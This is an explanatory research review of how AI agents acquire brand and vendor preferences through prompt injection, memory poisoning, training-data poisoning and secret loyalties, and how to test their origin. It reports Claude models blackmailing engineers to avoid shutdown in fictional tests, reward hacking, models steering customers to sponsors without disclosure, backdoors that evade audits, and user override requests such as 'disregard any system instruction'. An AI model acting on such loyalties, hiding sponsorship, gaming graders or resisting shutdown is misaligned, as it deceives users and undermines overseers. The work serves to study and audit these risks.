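# Whether an AI agent's preference survives contrary instructions and rewording, and what that shows about where the preference came from

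## Where an agent's preference can come from and how its persistence is tested

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a booking system, so that it can carry out tasks for someone. Often several options satisfy the request, and the agent has to pick one. If it tends to pick the same kind of option over others that are equally good, it has a preference. An agent can have a preference in this sense whether or not it has feelings. Researchers measure a preference as a choice rate, the share of trials in which the model picks a given option.

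*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real New York hotels. Each task listed two or three hotels with details such as price, star rating and review score, and the model replied with a letter to choose one. Five models mostly chose whichever hotel was listed first. Of the other 23, eleven preferred all five hotel chains in the study to an otherwise identical independent hotel. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the strongest preference, favouring Wyndham by 2.17 in log-odds, or about 90% of choices between a Wyndham and an independent matched on price and every measured mark of quality. Location accounted for part of this preference, which fell to 1.23, or about 77%, when neighbourhood was also held fixed.

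Nobody had told GPT-5.4 to favour Wyndham. Kireyev left the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation) empty, and the task text contained little besides the hotels' details. This suggests that the tendency came from the model itself, though Kireyev adds that behaviour alone cannot settle whether the remaining tendency is a true preference or a brand association absorbed in training. A travel app's customer would find the source harder to identify, because the agent works under instructions the customer never sees, reads listings the hotels wrote, and may carry notes from earlier trips. If it books the same chain every time, the bookings alone don't show which of these influences, or the model itself, is the cause.

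### Three origins

An agent's preference can come from the text its model reads or from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that stay fixed while the agent works. An *injected preference* comes from the text. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes the system prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examines chat assistants whose operators steer customers towards sponsored products. Sellers write many of the listings and web pages that an agent retrieves. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for shopping agents, some businesses put text resembling system instructions into their descriptions. Other developers supply "skills", reusable instruction files that an agent loads for one kind of task. In *A Finger on the Scale* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues added plausible-sounding criteria and examples to a shopping skill without changing the products or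 the customer's request, and the agent then picked the sports brand Li-Ning in 81% of trials.

To an outside observer, injection through an agent's memory looks more like training than other kinds of injection do. An assistant with memory saves facts and instructions from one session and uses them in later ones, so the preference outlasts the conversation that caused it. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 real companies to exploit assistants' memory. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. How well this worked varied between assistants and over time. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tracked malicious instructions through five memory systems and found all five susceptible, though the effects on later behaviour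 varied considerably. Unlike training, memory injection doesn't change the model's weights, and a user who finds the saved entry can delete it.

A *planted preference* is one that someone deliberately put in the model's weights through training data or rewards. This can happen at any stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish pages can try to influence the result. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to example requests. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Whoever writes the examples or marks the pairs can favor answers that name a particular hotel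 chain.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a simulated environment, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an Airbnb clone with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city. If its grader gave extra marks for one host's listings, training would push the model towards that host, provided that some attempts chose the host and others did not. Attempts with identical scores carry no training signal. Labs also reuse successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. They build some environments themselves and buy others from startups and data vendors.

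That supply chain affects who could plant a preference. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents as possible actors. The LessWrong writer draganover thinks bribing someone at a data vendor would be cheaper than scattering poisoned text across the web, and more likely to work. A developer could also plant a preference in its own model, and researchers routinely do so to study the result.

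An *incidental preference* is also in the weights, but nobody intended it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients. One brand was real and the other nine were invented. In 670 valid trials, in English and Chinese, the models recommended the real brand every time. But the preference worked only as a tiebreaker. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand the smallest advantage they tested, the models recommended it 64 to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. The lean towards Wyndham is probably incidental too, although the booking data don't rule out a planted preference.

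A preference can also move from one category to another. In one of the attacks in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a large "teacher" model encounters injected instructions while it collects examples of completed tasks, and a smaller "student" model then trains on those examples. An injected behaviour in the teacher becomes a planted one in the student. The category depends on where the preference's cause is when the agent chooses, and on how the cause got there.

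### Secret loyalties

In 2026, a group of papers and essays on secret loyalties gave research on planted preferences a more specific purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. An agent with a planted preference for one hotel chain would be a minor example. The more serious concern is models that write software for banks, brief officials or help train their successors.

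Banerjee and Aarne describe a range that runs from systematic political bias, which they expect ordinary evaluations to catch fairly easily, through backdoors, where a trigger phrase switches on some harmful behaviour, to secret loyalties. A full secret loyalty needs no trigger because the model looks for ways to help its principal in whatever situation it meets, which they judged to be beyond the models of the time. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both trigger and response in advance, while one who instils a loyalty supplies only a goal and leaves the model to work out what would serve it. There may then be no trigger for a defender to reconstruct, but the list of plausible principals is finite, so an auditor can check whether the model treats each one differently from comparable parties. Forethought's *ML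 research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists loyalties that operate all the time without a password among the most concerning attacks.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental models with narrow loyalties. The position paper's research agenda includes building more such models, testing existing detection methods on them, and studying which planting methods work in practice. It also covers the security of monitoring systems, which an attacker could also compromise, and ways to find and remove a loyalty after training.

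It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour where a preference came from. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. From the outside, this looks very much like a planted loyalty to the company's owner. xAI described it as an unintended by-product of the model knowing who had made it, which would make it incidental. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an outside attacker has to go through the training pipeline and leaves traces in logs, data and commit histories. Those traces are good evidence for anyone with access to the pipeline, but most customers, auditors and competitors can see only the model's behaviour.

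### Removing the context and challenging the preference

The obvious behavioural test is to remove the suspect text and run the task again. A tester can clear the memory, empty the system prompt, or replace the skill file with a clean one. If the preference disappears, it depended on that text. If it stays, the cause is in the weights or in other text that the tester missed. When this test is possible, it usually works better than subtler ones.

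Testers often can't remove the context that might be producing a preference. A customer can't empty the operator's system prompt, for example, and may not know which tool descriptions the agent has read. Removal can also give the wrong answer. Some planted preferences are *keyed*, meaning they appear only when a particular condition, the key, is present. If the key is a phrase in the system prompt, emptying the prompt stops the preference from appearing even though it is still in the weights. Removal also doesn't distinguish planted preferences from incidental ones, since both usually survive it.

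A *challenge* leaves the suspect text where it is and changes something else. Four kinds matter:

- A *neutrality request* instructs the agent to be unbiased without telling it how to choose, as in "compare these hotels impartially".
- A rewording keeps the task and changes its phrasing or layout.
- A new domain puts the same company into another sort of decision, for instance a choice of conference venue or of shares to buy.
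- A new language repeats the task in, say, Chinese.

"Pick the cheapest acceptable hotel" is a *criterion instruction*, meaning that it supplies a rule that decides the case rather than asking the agent to be neutral. An agent can follow the rule and still have its preference, because the rule leaves no tie for the preference to break. In Chu and Hou's models, for example, a brand that won every contest between identical products lost about 97% of the time to a clearly better rival, even though the weights were the same in both tests.

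How a preference responds to challenges may indicate where it came from. An injected preference depends on a piece of text that competes with all the other text in the model's context. A later instruction can override it, and an instruction about hotels in English may not affect a question about shares in Chinese. A preference in the weights doesn't depend on text that a new instruction could cancel, and the model uses its weights to process every input. One might therefore predict that planted and incidental preferences, which are in the weights, survive challenges better than injected ones.

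There are decent reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Training can tie a preference to the wording of the training examples, so a paraphrase might be enough to make it disappear. Injected text can be very general, and its writers have a strong incentive to make it so. All the memory prompts that Microsoft collected included phrases meant to carry over into future conversations. Models also learn in training to defer to the system prompt, so an operator's instruction may well override a user's request for neutrality.

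### Measuring what survives

Testing the hypothesis takes a number that means the same thing across experiments. Let p be the rate at which the model picks the favoured option with no challenge, q the rate under the challenge, and c the rate for a control that lacks the preference. *Retention* is the share of the preference's effect that remains:

R = (q − c) / (p − c)

Suppose an agent choosing between two equally good hotels picks its favoured chain 80% of the time, and 65% of the time after a request to be neutral. A control picks that chain 50% of the time. Then R = (0.65 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.5, so half of the preference survived. Ignoring the control and dividing 0.65 by 0.80 would give 81%. This error grows as the challenge removes more of the preference. If the request had brought the agent down to 50%, no preference would remain, but the naive ratio would still be 0.63. A negative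 R means that the agent overcorrected and now picks the chain less often than the control does.

Researchers have to measure the control rate because it may not equal an even split. With the clean skill file, Li and colleagues' agent already chose Li-Ning in 37% of trials, so the edits that brought the rate to 81% added only 44 points. In their other task, the agent chose one of five Python packages. An even split would put the target package at 20%, but the agent almost never chose it with the clean file and chose it in 63% of trials after the edits.

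The right control depends on the suspected origin of the preference. For an injected preference, it is the same model given a clean version of the text, and for a planted one, it is the same model trained without the planted material. Incidental preferences have no equivalent control, because no copy of the model exists without its ordinary training. Researchers instead compare the model's choices with the share each option would get if the model had no preference, such as Chu and Hou's 10% for each of ten identical products.

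The formula also assumes that the challenge doesn't change the control rate, but it may. When Kireyev added one sentence asking six of the models to book for a value-conscious client, all six gave more weight to quality relative to price, which would shift the bookings of any chain with good reviews. It is safer to run the control under the challenge too, then subtract the challenged control rate from q and the unchallenged control rate from p.

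Retention (R) is unreliable when the original effect is small. If p is 0.55 and c is 0.50, an error of two percentage points in q changes R by 0.4. R is undefined when p equals c, which can happen even with a strong preference. For example, if a model already picks a famous moisturiser every time, planting a preference for it cannot raise the choice rate.

If planted preferences retain more of their effect than injected ones, high retention is an *origin signature*, a pattern of behaviour that is more likely under one origin than under another. Finding that planted preferences keep 90% of their effect therefore doesn't establish a signature until someone has measured injected ones under the same challenge. How far a signature should shift a judgement about a particular agent also depends on how common each origin was to begin with. A pattern can distinguish one pair of origins but not another.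 Chu and Hou's real brands won every trial in both English and Chinese, with no sign that anyone had planted the preference, so survival across languages could be evidence against an injected preference without helping to tell a planted one from an incidental one.

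## Why training can produce a broad preference or one tied to a condition

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent on a thousand hotel bookings, all in English, where the right answer is always the same chain. Several rules fit these examples: choose this chain whatever the task, choose it for hotels, choose it when the customer writes in English, or choose it when the prompt looks like a booking form. These rules lead to different choices only in cases outside the training examples.

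All of these rules fit the examples, so the examples alone can't determine how broad the preference will be. Its breadth also depends on the rest of the training data, the model's starting point, and which rule gradient descent reaches first. (Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on the training cases.) A new domain or language tests the preference on cases where these rules would lead to different behavior.

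### A toy model

A model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show the problem. An agent chooses between brand A and an equally good brand B. Let k = 1 if some feature of the task, the key, is present, and k = 0 if it is absent. The log-odds of choosing A are

log-odds(A) = b + w·k

Here b is a general lean towards A, and w is an extra lean that applies only with the key. Log-odds of x mean the agent picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x), so log-odds of 0 mean an even split. Both b and w start at zero.

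If the agent trains only on cases where the key is present and the right answer is A, each step raises b in proportion to 1 − p and w in proportion to k(1 − p), where p is the agent's current probability of picking A. Since k is always 1 in these cases, b and w grow equally. When b + w reaches 4, each is 2, and the agent picks A 98% of the time with the key. Without the key, only b affects the choice, and the agent still picks A 88% of the time, although it has never trained on such a case.

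The training cases constrain only the sum of b and w. The agent would behave the same on all of them with b = 4 and w = 0 as with b = 0 and w = 4, but the first preference ignores the key and the second vanishes whenever the key is absent. Gradient descent from zero lands halfway between, at b = 2 and w = 2. If a control picks A half the time, retention after removing the key is then 79%, even though the log-odds have halved. Choice rates flatten out near 100%, so a strong preference can weaken considerably before its choice rate changes much.

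If training also includes cases without the key, with the right answers split evenly between A and B, those cases pull b down whenever it is above zero. The cases with the key still push b up, but w alone can produce the right answers there, and the push weakens as the agent gets them right. Over time b falls to 0. If the total with the key is again 4, the agent picks A 98% of the time with the key and 50% of the time without it.

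The added cases are counterexamples to the broad rule, and in the toy model they determine how broad the preference is. The attacker's wishes affect the preference only through the data. An attacker who wants to favour A on one website, and supplies examples only from that website, gets a preference that extends to other sites. An attacker who wants to favour A everywhere may get a narrow preference if the developer's ordinary data contain enough balanced choices.

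The toy model is much simpler than a language model, which represents a task through many overlapping features, so it's unclear whether an English counterexample about hotels constrains a choice of shares made in Chinese. A language model's later training also starts from pretrained weights rather than from zero, and reinforcement learning uses scores for the model's own attempts rather than right answers.

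### Counterexamples in language models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran an experiment similar to the toy one on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model under one fixed system prompt and tested it under others. One trained behaviour was using the word "goblin" in answers, which is about as arbitrary as mentioning a brand. Another was reward hacking, here writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

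The counterexamples were the original model's answers, sampled with no system prompt and mixed into the training data. The table gives the rate of each behaviour after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no counterexamples | Other prompts, no counterexamples | Training prompt, with counterexamples | Other prompts, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
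| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

In all four cases the behaviour stayed strong under the training prompt and dropped sharply elsewhere. The counterexamples covered only conversations with no system prompt, yet they also suppressed the behaviour under many other prompts that the training never included, a wider effect than one would expect from the toy model. Related training made backdoors with four kinds of trigger more precise, reducing misbehaviour when the trigger was absent and leaving it about as common when the trigger was present. An attacker could use the same method to create a preference tied to a trigger.

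When training included no counterexamples, how broadly a behaviour spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, covering 15 system prompts, four behaviours and the two base models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Behaviours learned under prompts that moved it further spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour in every context. On their account, training under a bland prompt changes this persona, while training under an unusual one mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

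The toy model behaves similarly if the key is more conspicuous, with k equal to 3 instead of 1 when the key is present. Then w grows three times as fast as b, and each unit of w adds 3 to the total. When the total reaches 4, b is only 0.4, so without the key the agent picks A 60% of the time.

There is some evidence of the same division inside the models. Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained model's internal activity with the untrained model's at chosen positions in the text. For narrow behaviours, this removed more of the effect at the system prompt than at the markers that open the assistant's turn in every conversation. For broad behaviours, the reverse was true. The system prompt corresponds loosely to w, and the markers to b.

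Earlier training also affects how far a preference spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, sycophancy that they later trained under other prompts spread further. The gap between its rate under the training prompt and its average rate elsewhere shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. The same poisoned examples could therefore produce a broad preference in one model and a narrow one in another, depending on stages of training that the attacker never saw. All of these contexts were system prompts, so it is still unknown whether distance from the default also predicts spread across conversations or documents. The correlations also don't establish how far a preference would spread in a new product category.

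### Diversity, ease and prior beliefs

More varied training cases should also broaden a preference. Suppose the toy agent's training cases come equally from four settings, each with its own w. Every case raises b, but only a quarter raise any given w. When b + w reaches 4 in each setting, b is 3.2 and each w is 0.8. In a new, fifth setting, the agent picks A 96% of the time, compared with 88% after training in a single setting.

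This arithmetic also suggests why a general solution might be easier to learn than a narrow one. A general lean of 4 takes one number, while four separate leans take four numbers of the same size. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning real models produces general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic, on measures of efficiency and stability.

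Zhang and colleagues looked for an exception by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. An exception would be a run that learned the bad advice at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned on other questions. They found no meaningful case, and apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested on more questions. This fits the claim that the general solution is the default, but they varied only the schedule, for one model and one dataset. Zhao and colleagues' counterexamples show that a model can readily learn a narrow solution when the data penalise the broad one.

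A model's existing beliefs should also affect the result. If the toy agent starts with a lean towards A of b = 1, training on keyed cases up to a total of 4 raises b to 2.5, and the agent picks A 92% of the time without the key. If b starts at −1, it ends at 1.5, and the agent picks A 82% of the time without the key. A preference for a famous chain might therefore spread further than one for an obscure chain after training to the same strength.

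### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. Researchers have since produced the effect in many other models, and by training on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and reward hacking.

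In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count misbehaviour as emergent only if fine-tuning increased it, if both the question and the harmful content fall outside the training domain, and if it isn't just a loss of ability. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of these, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. So the bad answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning on the topic alone.

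Training answers don't have to be malicious to have a broad effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of anthropomorphic research on misalignment, reports that after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, or 5.9%. The rate was 4.5% for scatological preferences and 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately insecure code. These rates are low, but they suggest that training a model to have odd tastes can also affect how it answers unrelated questions.

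Trained behaviours also spread unevenly. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of eight behaviours, such as deception or discrimination, had increased. Zhang and colleagues found that harmlessness scores varied widely between individual questions, from 73 to 99. The model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores afterwards. This supports the idea that a model's state before fine-tuning influences where a trained behaviour will spread.

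A model's starting point may also explain why the effect sometimes fails to appear. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in the versions specialized for coding. The paper also warns against treating answers within the training domain as evidence that the behavior has spread. One standard test question is how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice may well answer it badly without having generalized. The same mistake is easy to make when testing product preferences. If an agent is trained to prefer a hotel chain and then asked to plan a business trip, the task may look new, but the agent may just be choosing a hotel again.

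Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, as few as 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. They conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on surface features of the data.

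Their result matters for counterexamples in general, because counterexamples can differ from the other training examples in more than the intended condition. If every example that favours brand A is short and every balanced example is long, the model could learn to favour A only in short answers. An auditor whose rewording leads to longer answers could then switch the preference off without knowing why.

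Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread. Domingues and colleagues describe a dispute in which some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona the model already has, while others point to the intent implied by the data or to the training process itself. Each account rests on different models and datasets, so the existing results can't show which is right. Emergent misalignment is also an imperfect guide to product preferences because it involves new kinds of behaviour, such as deception after training on code, whereas a broad brand preference is the same choice made in more situations.

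### When alignment training carries over

Anthropic has met the opposite problem, good behaviour that fails to spread. In tests that put Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and included no work with tools. In effect, training had unintentionally tied some of the models' good behaviour to chat, so it didn't carry over when they acted as agents. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

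Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios resembling the tests, with answers that always avoided the misconduct. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used answers that also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%. Even so, training on test-like cases didn't reduce misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on test-like scenarios.

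Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on a very different dataset, made up of ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

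Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based training environments. The tasks didn't require the tools, but the model still improved faster on the agentic tests. This is fairly direct evidence that variety broadens what a model learns, although the effect was small.

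Kutasov and colleagues favor the explanation that the model has to learn why an action is right. An example that merely avoids blackmail is compatible with the rule "avoid blackmail in stories like this one", while an example that explains the principle leaves less room for such a narrow reading. But the datasets differed in several ways at once, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Anthropic also can't yet reliably predict the outcome of training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company needs interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

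### An environment that rewards one vendor

Suppose the grader for a simulated office-supply shop adds points whenever the agent buys from one vendor. The agent would earn the same reward by learning "buy from this vendor" or "buy from this vendor on this site." The preference is more likely to carry over to other settings if the environment covers many products and uses a generic system prompt, and if the model already favored the vendor before this training. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on successful attempts that describe the vendor as unusually trustworthy, that stated reason might also lead the model to favor the vendor when choosing a caterer.

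A habit rewarded in one context can carry over to others. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any test function the model wrote for itself as long as the function ran without an error. The model exploited this flaw in 50% of answers under the training prompt and in 54% under a prompt that forbade it. They also cite an accident at OpenAI, where rewards for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led a chatbot to mention goblins in unsuitable conversations under other personas.

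But trained behaviour doesn't always resist instructions so well. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. It accepted them every time with no system prompt, but only 26% of the time with a prompt telling it to refuse. The untrained model never hacked the grader or accepted the requests under these conditions, so retention was about 108% for the coding exploit and 26% for harmful requests, even though both behaviours were in the weights.

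If the simulated shop has its own tool names and page layout, the model may learn to favour the vendor only when they are present. Counterexamples from other environments would do more to confine the habit, but many neutral-looking tasks don't supply any. A fair grader gives two equally good vendors the same score, so reinforcement learning doesn't change the preference. Supervised examples with evenly split choices do push the preference towards zero.

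Tasks with an obvious best answer also do little to correct the preference. Suppose the toy agent has a general lean of b = 2 towards A, and a quality advantage for either brand is worth 6 in log-odds. The agent will choose the better brand nearly every time, so training has few mistakes to correct. Balanced training on such cases pushes b down about one-fortieth as strongly as supervised training on evenly split ties. A developer could train a shopping agent on thousands of tasks with clear winners and still leave its tiebreaking preference almost intact.

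A more general remedy is to penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. Zhao and colleagues added this penalty to the coding experiment, but only in conversations with no system prompt. Reward hacking fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, including the one used in training, and the model kept most of its gain in coding accuracy. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the exploit by chance, so the faulty reward had little reward hacking to reinforce.

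A vendor preference would probably be harder to stop this way. The untrained agent already buys from each of two equal vendors about half the time, so the reward has plenty of attempts to reinforce from the start. The penalty would also be mild, because it compares the logarithms of the new and old probabilities. Moving from an even split to always choosing one vendor adds a penalty of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, per choice. The penalty for a behaviour that the original model almost never produced can be many times larger.

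## Experiments with preferences placed in the prompt

Injecting a preference requires no training, and one sentence in a system prompt is often enough. An experimenter can then add a challenge and measure how much of the preference remains. Much of the evidence comes from one imaginary travel website, on which two research groups together tested more than thirty models.

### A sponsored flight to Mumbai

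Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and included an instruction to prioritise their flights. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two. The sponsor's flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other airline's between $500 and $699. Their schedules were similar, so the customer had little reason to pay more.

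Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Wu and colleagues worded the sponsorship instruction as a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying it.

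The three sponsors changed at random from trial to trial. If a model already favoured Emirates, that preference would make it more likely to choose the sponsored flight in some trials and less likely in others, so the effect would largely average out. The test is also harder than a choice between equally priced flights, because the instruction has to outweigh a price gap of at least $500.

The customer's circumstances made a difference too. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers, such as a neurosurgeon, in 64% of trials, and to poorer ones, such as a fast-food worker, in 49%. Wu and colleagues then varied the customer's wealth and the website's commission, and fitted an equation to each model's choices:

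log-odds(sponsored) = α − β · (extra cost / wealth) + γ · (commission in dollars)

Here α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsor, β is how strongly it responds to the customer's cost, and γ is how strongly it responds to the company's gain. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, and in 88 to 93% when the customer had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most five percentage points. The strength of this injected preference therefore depends on the customer's budget. A tester who rewords the task and happens to mention a tight budget could make it almost disappear without challenging the sponsorship instruction.

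Customers often can't tell from a model's answer that its preference came from an instruction in the prompt. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and in 89% of those cases it didn't disclose the sponsorship. Across all the models, non-disclosure averaged 65%.

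### Changing the operator's instruction

If an injected preference depended on the exact wording of its instruction, paraphrasing that instruction should weaken it. Wu and colleagues tried two paraphrases. One told the model to guide customers towards buying from the website's partners, and the other said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. Neither changed the recommendation rates significantly (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66). This doesn't prove that the rates were equal, but there is no sign that the preference depended on a particular phrase. The paraphrases changed the instruction and left the customer's request alone, so they didn't challenge the preference.

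Wu and colleagues also added a sentence after the sponsorship instruction in the system prompt. Depending on the version, it instructed the model to act only in the customer's best interests, act only in the website's, or consider both equally. Most models moved in the intended direction, but many still often failed to choose the cheaper flight when instructed to act for the customer.

Three models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight far more often in all but one case, frequently above 90%, even when the added sentence told them to serve only the customer. If a model without the sponsorship instruction never chose the more expensive flight, a rise from 50% to 90% would be a retention of 180%. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking recommended the sponsored flight much less often, whichever party the sentence favoured. Wu and colleagues describe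 these models as becoming more polarised, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause. This result makes it risky to assume that a request for fairness will at least push an injected preference in the right direction.

A model's weights also limit how much an injected instruction can change its behavior. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders when the models thought this necessary for the user's benefit, then gave them a user who was short of money. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, while every other model recommended them at least 60% of the time. The same kind of text can therefore produce a strong preference in one model and hardly any in another, because their training differed.

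### Four requests from the customer

Only the operator can edit the system prompt, but a customer can add requests to the conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* tested the effect of such requests by rerunning the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsorship instruction stayed in the system prompt, and one of four requests was added to the customer's message after the list of flights. Each request was at most thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

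The first request was to disregard any system instruction to favour sponsored airlines. The second was a rule to choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship. The third was to drop the role of the website's assistant and act as the customer's independent travel adviser. The fourth was to give a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Each model completed 100 trials per condition. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

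| Model | No request | Ignore the instruction | Cheapest-flight rule | Change of role | Table, then cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten open models | 46.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 20.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 13% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| granite-4.0-micro | 48% | 8% | 14% | 41% | 8% |
| gemma-4-E4B | 45% | 2% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 3% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
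| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 3% | 13% | 6% | 0% |

Requesting a comparison table reduced sponsored recommendations the most. Without a request, the ten open models made 469 sponsored recommendations in 1,000 trials. In the matching trials with the table, they dropped 465 of those and made six new ones. Only granite-4.0-micro, a small model from IBM, still recommended the sponsored flight in more than 1% of trials.

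Changing the model's role was much less reliable. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 81% to 4%, but granite-4.0-micro's only from 48% to 41%. With 100 trials in each condition, the standard error of granite's drop is about seven points, so the new role may have had no effect on that model. The rates for Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-VL-8B each rose by a point. The researchers suggest that some models treated the new role as creative role-play and kept following the system prompt. This fits the numbers, but they didn't test it.

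They use the *instruction hierarchy*, a proposal to train models to give system prompts priority over users, to explain why 13% remained in gpt-oss-120b after the request to ignore the instruction. A model trained this way should resist a user who asks it to overrule the operator. But the same request reduced the figure to 3% in GPT-4o and zero in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so if these models had this training, it did little to protect a mild commercial suggestion.

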